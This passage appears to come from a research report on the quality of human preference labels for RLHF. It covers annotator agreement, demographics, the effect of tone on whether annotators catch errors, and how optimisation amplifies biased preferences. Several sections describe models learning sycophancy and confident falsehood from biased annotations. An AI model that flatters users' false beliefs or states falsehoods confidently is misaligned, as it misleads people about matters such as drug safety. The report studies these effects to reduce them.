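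Ghafouri and colleagues answer several objections to their argument. One is that statistical models can already handle unreliable annotators, for example by giving each a reliability weight. They reply that such a weight treats different failures alike, when an answer with no opinion behind it should be dropped and one that depends on the question's wording calls for a better question. This reply seems right, and it doesn't depend on the disputed percentages. They answer the objection that errors average out over many annotators by saying that systematic errors don't. They also reject the suggestion that annotators are merely careless, saying that the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently. They found that demographic and psychological traits barely predict the inconsistency, so a recruiter can't screen for it in advance.

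They concede that nobody knows how common the problem is across RLHF data, or whether filtering or weighting annotators by these checks would produce a better reward model. Repeats are still worth including because they show how noisy the labels are. Using them to decide whose judgements to delete is riskier, particularly if it makes the remaining panel stricter.

### What agreement between annotators shows

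Data suppliers usually report agreement between annotators rather than agreement with oneself. Raw agreement is hard to interpret, because two people who choose at random will often match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching labels, and p_e is the share expected if each annotator used each label just as often but chose labels independently of the item. Kappa is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

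In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, pairs of annotators made the same choice 59% of the time. The three options had overall shares of 43%, 37% and 20%, so the agreement expected by chance is p_e = 0.43² + 0.37² + 0.20² = 0.36, and kappa is (0.59 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.36. They report 0.40 because they used a weighted kappa, which counts it as a larger disagreement when two annotators choose opposite responses than when one chooses a response and the other chooses "no preference".

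Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 5 of 100 answers as unsafe but never the same ones. They agree on 90 of the 100, but on none of the answers either marked unsafe, which are the ones the evaluator cares about. Kappa is slightly negative (−0.05).

A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are right. For example, two datasets might each contain pairs of one true and one false answer, in random order, with annotators choosing the false answer 30% of the time on average. In the first dataset, each annotator errs independently, and can do so on any pair. In the second, all annotators choose the false answer on the same 30% of pairs and the true answer on the rest, so they agree on every pair.

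| | Agreement between two annotators | Kappa | Majority of 5 wrong | Majority of 25 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent slips | 58% | 0.16 | 16% | 2% |
| Everyone fooled by the same pairs | 100% | 1.00 | 30% | 30% |

A buyer who chose by kappa would take the second dataset, even though adding annotators cannot improve it. Agreement in the first dataset is barely better than chance, but its labels become very accurate when enough people vote.

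More often, only some annotators will believe a false answer, as in the warfarin example. If 60% believe it, a majority vote of 5 annotators will be wrong 68% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 will be wrong 85% of the time. Two annotators will agree on that pair only 52% of the time, so low agreement can at least flag it for review, but the evaluator still needs a reference label to know which answer is right.

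Kappa is also easy to raise without improving the annotations. When Dsouza and Kovatchev dropped the items with the largest disagreements, about 10% of the single ratings and 13% of the comparisons, weighted kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.70 for the ratings and from 0.43 to 0.72 for the comparisons. They take this as a sign that the remaining data are of high quality, but deleting disagreements raises agreement by construction. A supplier that quotes a kappa should also say how many items it discarded before calculating it.

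### Who the annotators are

Even if one pool of annotators has stable preferences, another pool might prefer something else. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) tested this in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* with 23,404 people in the US and UK, balanced across 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, then said which was better. The researchers weighted the results to match census data.

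Age made the most difference. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. An evaluator with a mostly young panel could therefore recommend a model that older users like much less.

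Some of this movement is noise, because many of the lower-ranked models scored too closely to rank reliably. All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplies study participants and so benefits if evaluators decide they need balanced samples. The design is still much stronger than a public leaderboard where anyone can vote.

Balancing annotators by age and ethnicity within two English-speaking countries largely leaves out culture. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 candidate records and found only eight safety datasets that recorded both annotators' demographics and where they came from. They assigned annotators to cultural zones based on the World Values Survey. In models that accounted for each annotator's general strictness and each item's severity, adding the zone improved predictions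 beyond age, gender and ethnicity in six of the eight datasets.

Demographics and cultural zone, each taken alone, accounted for only about 5% of the variation between annotators overall, but differences on particular items can be large. Among annotators who judged an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church, none of the 8 from more secular countries found it offensive, while all 5 from more traditional countries did.

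To see how often this happens, Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four groups by how traditional or secular they are and how much they emphasize survival or self-expression. They counted an item as culturally sensitive if the majority in exactly one group would probably call it unsafe. Roughly 10% of items met this definition in most of the datasets, and about 3% met a stricter version. A panel without that group would have rated these items safe.

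They call this a rough estimate, and some of it is probably due to chance. A group needed only three votes on an item to count. If two groups cast three votes each and every vote is a coin toss, their rule still flags 22% of items, and the stricter rule flags 3%. But most of the datasets averaged 18 or more votes per item, and clear-cut items are much less likely to be flagged by accident. Even so, an evaluator who wants to act on such splits should first collect more votes on the flagged items.

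People's backgrounds are poor predictors of their individual ratings. In PluriHarms, people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings, and more educated, male or liberal people gave lower ones. Together, the demographic and psychological traits that Li and colleagues measured explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% once they allowed for combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27%. Quotas help include different viewpoints on the panel, but an evaluator can't infer an absent person's ratings from a few demographic details.

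Saakyan and colleagues recommend recruiting annotators by the country where they have lived longest or were born. Current residence may reflect a recent move, and people with two nationalities may report whichever brings better-paid work.

A panel that matches the census will contain very few pharmacists, so an evaluation that covers both drug interactions and tone may need two panels, one of experts and one representative of users. Checking whether ordinary annotators notice false claims at all requires a separate test.

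### What the instructions ask for

Annotators can also differ because they interpret the same criterion differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator might take to mean informative, another comforting and a third practical. Each can apply their own reading consistently, so repeats and rewordings won't expose the difference. Asking a few annotators to explain their choices aloud may reveal it sooner than statistics would.

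Dsouza and Kovatchev came close to testing instructions when they varied the form of the question, which changed the judgments almost as much as changing the annotator did. The same students judged each pair of responses both by choosing between them and by rating each from 1 to 5. The choice implied by a student's ratings matched their direct choice in only 60% of cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.50. Two students who both chose directly agreed in 59% of cases, with a kappa of 0.40.

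The students did the two tasks at different times, though, and never repeated either one, so some of the mismatch may be ordinary instability, which a few repeats in the same format would have measured. The items that caused strong disagreement also differed between formats, overlapping by only about 25%, so an item that looks ambiguous may just be awkward to judge in that format.

Allowing annotators to declare a tie also affects which preferences a study records. In Petrova and colleagues' study, participants declared a tie in only 10% of comparisons when picking an overall winner, but in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. Participants chose their own topics, so many conversations may have contained little that was relevant to trust, ethics or safety. Without a tie option, all of those ties would have been recorded as preferences.

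Written guidelines can push every annotator in the same direction, as Ouyang and colleagues' instruction to put helpfulness first may have done. An evaluator can measure the effect by randomly giving each annotator one of two versions of the guidelines. Suppose each version goes to 40 annotators, who each judge 10 pairs containing a true answer and a confidently stated false one. They choose the false answer 70% of the time with the first version and 60% with the second. The 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 7 points if the 400 judgements per version are treated as independent.

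They aren't independent, because judgements by the same person tend to resemble each other. The usual correction divides the sample by a design effect:

D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here n is the number of judgements per person, and ρ measures how similar one person's judgements are to each other, from 0 (no more similar than judgements from different people) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.1, D is 1.9, so the 400 judgements carry about as much information as 210 independent ones. The margin grows to about 9 points, and the difference is only just detectable. Adding 40 annotators would help more than giving the existing ones another 10 pairs each.

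Rewording an instruction can change the criterion itself. Ghafouri and colleagues note that asking whether a response is "accurate and complete" rather than "accurate" changes what annotators should judge, so one would hope for a different result. But if two phrasings of the same criterion give different results, part of the score comes from how the instructions are worded.

### Working conditions as a hypothesis

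An annotator following the same instructions may judge answers differently after weeks of reading disturbing material. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* hypothesizes that annotators under sustained strain come to prefer answers that immediately validate the user's feelings and delay practical advice. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and the paper claims no direct evidence that strain has altered anyone's comparisons.

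The paper uses illustrative values to show why the effect would matter if it exists. Suppose 20% of comparisons come from annotators in such a state, and the state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. The overall preference then shifts by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, however many people take part. Shared conditions also reduce the effective sample size. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and ρ within each group is 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so the data are equivalent to those from about 48 independent people. Nobody has measured ρ for RLHF annotators.

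If the hypothesis is right, annotators' preference for validating answers should rise with their exposure to distressing content. In models trained on those preferences, the effect should be strongest on prompts about topics such as trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral questions. The hypothesis would lose support if annotators' choices stayed stable over time after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions.

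A company that keeps annotator identities and timestamps could test this by placing the repeated items it already needs at random points before and after distressing work. Ordinary tiredness could also make annotators' judgments drift, but drift mainly on emotional prompts and mainly after distressing material would fit the hypothesis better.

The paper's proposed pilot study can't settle the question because it would compare three training stages of Tülu 3 8B, and much of that model's preference data came from GPT-4o's ratings. Held-out comparisons from the same workforce can't settle it either, since they would contain the same shift.

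### When to keep disagreement

Some disagreement will remain even when annotators give the same ratings twice, don't react to irrelevant wording and understand the criterion in the same way. If they aren't disagreeing about a fact, the difference probably reflects what they value. Li and colleagues argue for keeping such disagreement on borderline harms, where a single label hides it. They also found that models predict harm ratings better when fitted to individual annotators, which would be hard to explain if the differences were only noise.

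To preserve disagreement, evaluators need to store each person's rating with an anonymous identifier and report the split as well as the majority. Suppose 95% of annotators find one cautious warfarin answer acceptable and 55% accept another. A majority label records both as acceptable, although 45% of the panel objected to the second. If the objections come mostly from older people, who are more likely to take warfarin, the developer needs to know that before choosing the model's default tone.

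The decision rule can depend on how harmful a mistake would be. For safety, an evaluator might send an answer for review whenever most members of any one group call it unsafe, even if the panel as a whole would pass it. This will catch more real problems but also raise more false alarms from small samples, so each group needs enough votes to make its majority meaningful.

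## Testing whether annotators notice false statements

A panel of annotators can be stable, balanced and clear about its instructions and still approve false statements. To test for this, an evaluator asks the annotators to mark errors in answers that already have reference labels, without showing them the labels. The evaluator then calculates the detection rate (the share of false answers they marked) and the false alarm rate (the share of true answers they marked).

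To find out why annotators miss errors, researchers also need to change one surface feature of the answers while keeping the claims the same. For example, the false claim that ibuprofen has no effect on warfarin can be stated plainly, or introduced with "I'm not sure, but I think" or "I'm certain that". The true answers need the same three versions. Each annotator should see only one version of an item, chosen at random, because someone who sees two will probably guess what the test is about.

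It is tempting to leave out the true answers, since the worry is about missed errors. These invented results show why the test needs them:

| Wording | False answers marked | True answers marked | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 63% | 25% | 1.0 |
| Plain | 39% | 10% | 1.0 |
| Emphatic | 23% | 4% | 1.0 |

The last column measures how well annotators tell false answers from true ones:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

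Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Marking answers at random gives a d′ of 0. In the example d′ is the same in every row, so the wording changes how much doubt annotators need before they mark anything, but not their ability to tell false from true. Clearer instructions about when to mark might correct for this. If d′ fell for emphatic answers, the annotators would need better evidence. Either way, an evaluator who only counted marks would conclude that emphatic answers contain fewer errors.

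With 100 false answers per version, the 16-point gap between plain and emphatic wording has a margin of error of about 13 points, even if all the judgements are independent. A much smaller test will detect only very large effects.

### Assertive tone

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran two such experiments. The first covered 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models from 2023 wrote most of them, and the rest were human-written texts from the datasets. One group of crowdworkers answered ten yes-or-no questions about each output: whether it was harmful, ungrammatical, repetitive, off topic or badly formatted, and whether it refused a reasonable request, went beyond what a chatbot can do, contradicted itself, misrepresented the request or stated something false. A different group rated overall quality from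 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts the quality score from the error marks. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. Four of the ten error types had zero weight, but these were also the rarest, so the regression had few examples of them.

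The low weight on factual errors may mean that annotators care little about truth, or that they didn't see the errors, since the people who rated quality were not instructed to check facts. Unreliable marks also pull a regression weight towards zero, and the marks for factual errors were the least reliable. Agreement on them was 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic similar to kappa but more stable when labels are rare, compared with 0.94 for refusals. The weights therefore depend partly on how easy each error is to spot.

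The experiment also included decoys, answers that the same model had written to a different prompt. Annotators rated the decoy below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also marked the decoys as factually wrong more often, although they were told to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators form an overall impression first, which then influences their separate judgements. A good first impression would presumably make errors harder to notice in the same way.

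The second experiment varied the tone. Hosking and colleagues gave five models a hidden instruction to answer cautiously, assertively, in simple language or in complex language, or no such instruction. This produced 1,500 outputs. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated quality, marked errors, and scored how assertive and complex each output was. The three researchers then checked 300 outputs for each type of error themselves to estimate the true rates. The table leaves out refusals.

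| Tone requested | False statements: annotators | False statements: researchers | Request misrepresented: annotators | Request misrepresented: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

By the annotators' marks, the assertive answers were the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, but the researchers' marks give the opposite order. Even if every answer the annotators marked as false was false, they caught at most about 57% of the false answers in the cautious group, 21% in the group with no requested tone and 9% in the assertive group.

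These are upper limits on the detection rates, because some of the marks must have been false alarms. The published rates are compatible with the same 9% detection rate for all three kinds of answer. In that case annotators would have wrongly marked almost none of the true assertive answers, about 3% of the true answers with no requested tone and about 7% of the true cautious ones. So the experiment doesn't show whether annotators miss more errors in assertive answers or are less inclined to mark assertive answers in general, true or false. It does show that crowdworkers' marks are a poor basis for comparing models that differ in tone.

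The researchers' own judgements could be biased too, because they knew the hypothesis and could recognise each output's tone from its wording. They also checked only about 60 outputs per tone. Their percentages for false statements are consistent with counts of 6 in 48, 12 in 59 and 14 in 57. A count of 6 in 48 is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 25%, which includes the annotators' 7.1%. For assertive answers, the gap between the annotators' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% is far too large to be explained by chance. An evaluator repeating the test could have someone rewrite each claim in neutral wording before independent fact-checkers judge it.

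Changing the tone also changed the content of the models' answers. When Cohere's Command 52B was asked how to make sloe gin, its cautious answer claimed little knowledge of it and described how to make ordinary gin instead. Its assertive answer gave a recipe that boils the sloes in water. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong. Evaluators can avoid this problem by editing finished answers by hand and changing only the phrases that express doubt or certainty. This takes more work than a hidden instruction, but they need only a hundred or so false answers.

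Assertiveness also correlated with quality scores, at 0.68 compared with 0.53 for complexity. Assertiveness and quality therefore share 46% of their variation, which is a lot for a matter of tone. However, annotators rated how "assertive and persuasive" the output was, and a persuasive text is arguably better, particularly when the task is to sell a product. Hosking and colleagues also note that they can't tell whether assertiveness raises perceived quality or quality makes an answer seem more assertive.

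They found that Llama 2 13B, the only model in the set trained with full RLHF, was more assertive than the others at a given level of quality. They call this finding preliminary because the models differ in many ways besides training method. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, whose Command 52B was the least assertive for its quality.

### Hedging

Annotators may dislike wording that expresses doubt more than they like emphatic wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested how people act on each kind of wording and measured how often each appears in the answers that annotators choose.

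In the first part of the study, 25 people in the US saw a series of questions about obscure capital cities, such as that of Palau. They saw only the opening words of an AI agent's answer to each question, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's", and had to decide whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. When the opening expressed certainty, they relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time. When it expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. They relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" about as often as on emphatic ones. Readers therefore take a plain statement as certain, and they trust a false one almost as much as if the model had claimed certainty.

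For the second part, Zhou and colleagues searched four datasets used to train an open reward model. Expressions of certainty appeared in 2.72% of the chosen texts and 2.95% of the rejected ones, and expressions of doubt in 4.47% and 5.02%, respectively. In direct pairings, hedged texts were chosen 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones, while plain texts were chosen 9% more often than emphatic ones.

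These differences are small. If 9% less often means that annotators chose the hedged text 91 times for every 100 times they chose the plain one, they chose the plain text in 52% of the pairs. The counts also don't show that the annotators were wrong, because the datasets don't label which statements are true. A writer who hedges may know less, and the rejected answer may have been worse in other ways. One of the four datasets is also synthetic, so its choices probably don't record human judgement.

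The reward model trained on this data penalized doubt much more strongly. Zhou and colleagues gave it a question about a capital, followed by only the opening words of an answer. Its scores averaged 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.9 between plain and hedged openings corresponds to a 99.7% preference for the plain ones. The training data probably contained few such fragments, so the scores may not carry over to complete answers.

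Zhou and colleagues' finding that annotators don't favour emphasis is compatible with Hosking and colleagues' results. The correlation of 0.68 covers the whole range from timid to forceful, so a penalty for timid answers would produce a high correlation even if annotators rated forceful answers no higher than plain ones. The error marks fit this explanation. With about 300 outputs per tone, the fall from 4.3% with no requested tone to 2.2% with an assertive one could be chance, but the gap between 7.1% for cautious answers and 2.2% for assertive ones probably isn't.

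The two studies also measured different behaviour. An annotator may find "I'm 100% certain" off-putting and choose the plainer answer, yet still be less inclined to check the emphatic claim. Zhou and colleagues also counted set phrases, whereas Hosking and colleagues asked for an authoritative manner throughout the answer, which an answer can have without using any of those phrases.

An evaluator with money for only one comparison should therefore test hedged against plain wording. Both studies found an effect there, and the comparison helps show whether the evaluation penalises a model for admitting doubt. There is little evidence that hedging leads people to check answers, a benefit that would make their aversion to it easier to accept. In *Der Einfluss von Unsicherheitsmarkern*, a German-language university thesis on markers of uncertainty, readers trusted chatbots less when the answers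 used the subjunctive to hedge. The hedging had no significant effect on whether they looked for errors in the source text or adopted the chatbot's answer.

### Fluency and a friendly manner

Current models write so fluently that evaluators have to worsen the writing on purpose to test the effect of fluency. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, annotators already marked only about 1% of outputs as ungrammatical or misspelt. They marked 8.3% of the human-written texts as factually wrong, compared with 4.2% to 6.9% for the four models. Nobody checked the facts independently in that experiment, so the human-written texts may have contained more errors, or annotators may have missed more errors in the models' smoother writing.

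Complex language made little difference to how often annotators marked false statements. They found them in 5.1% of the simple answers and 4.4% of the complex ones, while the researchers found them in 25.0% and 18.6%, so annotators missed most of the errors in both.

According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, communication scientists there found that users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses ratings to measure truth, but it doesn't establish that the users missed the errors. If accuracy and eloquence each added one point to a rating, the two systems would tie even if every user had noticed the difference in accuracy. An evaluator needs to test eloquent and curt versions of both true and false answers, and to ask about errors separately from overall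 quality.

A friendly manner can also make people believe a chatbot more. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar on how a conversational manner affects trust in misinformation. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you, but a simple habit can help you* reports that the researchers built a fake health assistant and had 477 people use it. Some used a warm version that made small talk, remembered details and typed its replies out gradually, while others got instant, impersonal replies. The assistant gave false information, including the claim that ginger could outperform chemotherapy, and people who used the warm version trusted its answers more.

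Liao and Sundar's explanation is that conversation weakens people's assumption that machines are too rigid to make real judgement calls, so people scrutinise the content less. Annotators usually read a finished transcript, where they can't see delays or typing effects but can still see small talk and remembered details. Annotators who judge complete conversations may therefore be more exposed to this effect than those who judge single answers.

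This experiment used an assistant built for the purpose, so it tests people rather than any current model. Hosking and colleagues' detection figures, however, depend on the kinds of errors that models made in 2023. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, and the ones that remain may be harder to spot. Evaluators of a 2026 model should measure detection again on that model's own errors rather than reuse the 21% or 9% figures.

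### Length and citations

Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length until repetition became a problem. Longer answers may have been more useful, but their errors are also harder to catch. If 5% of a model's claims are false and errors occur independently, the chance of at least one false claim is 23% in an answer with 5 claims and 64% in an answer with 20. An annotator who has time to check only five claims, picked at random, will catch a single false claim every time in the short answer but only a quarter of the time in the long one.

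The corresponding test places the same false claim in a short answer and in a long one whose other claims are all true. It should also vary the false claim's position, because annotators may read the opening more carefully than the rest. Comparing the error marks on a model's short and long answers is not enough, because those answers differ in many ways besides length. This problem appears in Hosking and colleagues' data, where annotators marked factual errors more often in both short and long answers than in medium-length ones.

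*Search Arena* (2025), a study of people's votes between models that search the web, found that the number of citations influenced votes even when the cited pages didn't directly support the claims. Citations look like evidence that someone has already checked a claim, and opening the links takes longer than voting.

An evaluator can test how citations affect error detection by showing annotators the same false claim about warfarin with no reference, with a genuine page about ibuprofen that doesn't mention warfarin, or with a page that contradicts the claim. If annotators detect the error less often with the irrelevant page than with no reference, the mere presence of a citation is misleading them. If they do no better with the contradicting page than with the irrelevant one, they probably aren't reading either. Logging which links they open would confirm this.

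Annotators should judge separately whether a cited claim is true and whether the cited page supports it. Otherwise, it is unclear how to score a true claim with an irrelevant citation, and annotators will do so inconsistently.

### Agreement with the user

Annotators can also miss errors in answers that agree with a view the user states in the prompt. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people are more likely to prefer an answer that matches the user's views, and that they sometimes prefer a well-written answer that supports the user's mistake to a correct one. A model's tendency to give such answers is usually called sycophancy. Hosking and colleagues summarise the work as showing that optimising a model for preferences can sacrifice truthfulness in favour of sycophancy.

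An annotator who chooses a sycophantic answer may share the user's belief, take the user's word, or know that the user is wrong but think it rude to say so. Researchers can separate the last reason from the first two by asking annotators to mark errors as well as choose an answer. An annotator who marks a false claim and still prefers the answer containing it has noticed the error and decided something else matters more.

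The false answer should stay the same word for word while the prompt changes. In one version, the user only asks whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. In the second, the user adds that they've always understood the combination to be harmless, and in the third, that they've heard it can cause bleeding. If annotators detect the false answer 40% of the time after the neutral question, 30% after the mistaken belief and 55% after the correct one, they are taking the user's remark as a hint whether it is right or wrong. Without the third version, the evaluator might attribute the 10-point drop to politeness, when annotators were relying on the user for information.

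### What helps annotators

Hosking and colleagues paid annotators £0.60 to check each pair of outputs for errors, and median pay came to over £13 an hour, so a typical annotator spent less than three minutes on each pair. In the second experiment, annotators were supposed to use that time to look for seven kinds of error and check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Human-written answers like those in OASST1 contain about 18 claims each, so at half a minute per claim, checking two answers would take 18 minutes.

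Giving annotators more time costs more, but the evaluator can measure whether it is worth the money. At £13 an hour, ten minutes per pair costs about £2.17. Suppose that 100 pairs contain 40 false answers, and that annotators detect 20% of them with the short limit and 50% with the long one. With the short limit, the evaluator spends £60 and annotators find 8 false answers. With the long limit, the evaluator spends £217 and they find 20, so each of the 12 extra detections costs about £13. That is worth paying for advice about medicines, but perhaps not for product descriptions. These detection rates are invented, and extra time may achieve nothing if annotators don't use it to check the answers.

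In Liao and Sundar's experiment, half of the participants who could choose whether to verify the chatbot's information did so. According to Digital Trends, just seeing the verification button had almost no effect. People who compared the claims with real evidence trusted the chatbot much less and found the information less credible. Telling annotators that they may use a search engine may therefore have little effect. Requiring them to paste in the sentence that confirms or refutes each claim is more likely to make them check it.

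To measure how much checking claims helps annotators, an evaluator should choose at random which annotators check, since those who choose to check may have been more suspicious from the start. The items should include true claims as well as false ones. If checking lowers trust in true and false claims alike, the annotators have become warier but not more accurate.

Supplying a source helps only if annotators compare the answer with it closely. When an answer misrepresents the request, for instance by changing a fact in an article it is meant to summarise, the evidence is on the annotator's screen. But when no tone was requested, Hosking and colleagues' annotators marked such errors in only 5.0% of answers, while the researchers found them in 15.2%. Highlighting the passage relevant to each claim would reduce the searching, though whoever picks the passages can miss the relevant one. A model's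 explanation is a riskier aid than a passage, because people can rely too much on explanations that are convincing but wrong (Si and colleagues, 2023, cited by Hosking and colleagues).

The decoys exposed the influence of annotators' overall impressions, and asking for a verdict on each claim should weaken it. The form needs a third option for claims the annotator couldn't check. If an annotator confirms 60 of 100 claims, marks 10 as false and can't check the other 30, a yes-or-no form will probably record 90 claims as free of errors. Hosking and colleagues' annotators gave one verdict per type of error for the whole output, so the results support trying claim-by-claim marking but don't measure how much it helps.

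Annotators who looked for errors before giving a quality score produced scores that followed the error marks more closely, for almost every type of error. Evaluators who want scores to reflect truth should therefore ask about errors first. To learn what ordinary users would think, they should give the two tasks to separate groups, as Hosking and colleagues did for their main scores.

It is hard to tell how much expertise helps people notice false statements. In answers with no requested tone, the researchers found nearly five times as many false statements as the annotators did, but they also took more care, and they weren't specialists in the topics. Care alone may explain much of the difference. The researchers found repetition in 10.5% of the assertive answers and the annotators in 1.2%, although noticing repetition takes no expert knowledge. For the warfarin question, a fairer test would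 give pharmacists and ordinary annotators the same time and sources.

How the evaluator combines several annotators' marks can matter as much as who the annotators are. In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues collected four error verdicts per output and took the most common one, counting a tie as half an error. If each annotator independently catches 30% of false answers, this rule records 22% of them. Sending an answer for review whenever any of the four marks it as false would catch 76%, but it would also raise more false alarms. If each annotator independently marks 5% of true answers as false, 19% of true answers would go to review. The gain shrinks if all four miss the same errors.

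Finally, annotators can learn from feedback, although they may learn the wrong thing. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants played 50 rounds of the capitals game and were told after each one whether their decision was right. One group's agent sounded certain only when it was correct, and that group made the right decision 97% of the time, after the researchers excluded the worst-performing fifth. A second group's agent gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, when the group made the right decision 76% of the time. The group improved only to 86% afterwards, even though the agent's tone had become reliable. A third group, whose agent at first hedged some correct answers, recovered to 98%.

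These participants learned to rely on the agent's tone, which was sensible in that game. An annotator who does the same will approve confident falsehoods. Training items with feedback therefore need as many false answers among the confident ones as among the hedged ones, so that annotators can score well only by checking the claims.

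## Training on biased comparisons

When an annotator misses a confident falsehood, or notices it and prefers it anyway, the comparison counts in favour of the false answer. If annotators choose the false answer in 60% of pairs, how often the tuned model gives it depends on how strongly developers optimise, and can range from barely more than before tuning to almost always.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this amplification occurs. They studied sycophancy, defined narrowly as agreement with a user's false belief, but their main theorem applies to any behaviour that can be scored from the prompt and the answer.

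### How optimisation amplifies a preference

Shapira and colleagues write β for the strength of optimisation, so their β is the reciprocal of the penalty β in the RLHF objective, and a higher value means stronger optimisation. In this notation, the objective's exact solution reweights the starting model's answers by e^(βr), where r is the reward. Let g be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

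change in the behaviour's frequency = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)]

The covariance and the average are both taken over answers from the starting model. The denominator is always positive, so the behaviour becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with the exponentiated reward.

The warfarin question can illustrate the theorem with invented numbers, though Shapira and colleagues applied it to agreement with users. Suppose the starting model gives a confident false answer 20% of the time and a cautious true one 80% of the time, and annotators prefer the false one in 60% of pairs. The Bradley-Terry reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, so optimisation multiplies the odds of the false answer by 1.5^β. At β = 1, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.375, so the model gives the false answer 27.3% of the time. The covariance formula gives the same increase of 7.3 percentage points, since 0.2 ×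 0.8 × (1.5 − 1) / 1.1 = 0.073.

| How often annotators choose the false answer | Its share at the start | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 14.3% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 20% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 60% | 20% | 27.3% | 65.5% | 93.5% |
| 70% | 20% | 36.8% | 94.5% | 99.9% |

Strong optimisation therefore nearly eliminates the false answer if annotators choose it 40% of the time, but makes it the usual answer if they choose it 60% of the time.

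When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the formula simplifies:

change in frequency ≈ β · Cov(g, r) = β · p(1 − p) · (mean reward gap)

Here p is the behaviour's starting frequency, and the gap is the mean reward of answers that show the behaviour minus the mean reward of answers that don't. In the example, the approximation gives a rise of 6.5 points at β = 1, close to the exact value of 7.3.

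The factor p(1 − p) is tiny if the starting model almost never gives the false answer. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is effectively safe from amplification. That holds for weak optimisation, but strong optimisation can still make a rare false answer much more frequent. In the example, a false answer that starts at 1% rises to 7% at β = 5 and 37% at β = 10.

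Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by sampling N answers and returning the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-N selection, and its formula is similar:

change in frequency = N · Cov(g, U^(N − 1))

U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given one, so it depends only on how the answers rank. In the example, the false answer always ranks first, so best-of-N returns it whenever it appears among the samples. This happens with probability 1 − 0.8^N, which is 59% for N = 4 and 97% for N = 16. These figures would be the same whether annotators preferred the false answer 51% or 60% of the time. With real reward models, the scores of true and false answers overlap, which weakens the effect.

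### From annotators' choices to the reward gap

Real answers of the same type get different scores, so the reward gap has to be an average. Shapira and colleagues link it to the comparisons through what they call mixed pairs, which contain one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't:

B = average over mixed pairs of ln(P / (1 − P))

P is the probability that annotators choose the answer with the behaviour. If the Bradley-Terry model describes their choices exactly, B equals the mean reward gap, and a positive B means that weak optimisation makes the behaviour more common.

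Because B averages log-odds, it can have a different sign from a simple count of wins. Suppose nine in ten of the false warfarin answers beat the true one 60% of the time, and the tenth recommends such an absurd dose that it wins only 1% of the time. Annotators then choose the false answer in 54% of mixed pairs, but B is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595 = −0.095. Very weak optimisation would make false answers slightly rarer by removing the absurd ones. Once β exceeds about 0.1, the ordinary false answers increase by more than the absurd ones decrease, and at β = 10 false answers make up 93% of the total. An evaluator who relied on B alone would wrongly predict a decrease. Shapira and colleagues describe the reverse, where a few corrections with extremely high rewards cause strong optimisation to reduce a behaviour that weak optimisation increases.

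The Bradley-Terry model rarely fits people's choices exactly. For this case they prove a lower bound:

mean reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

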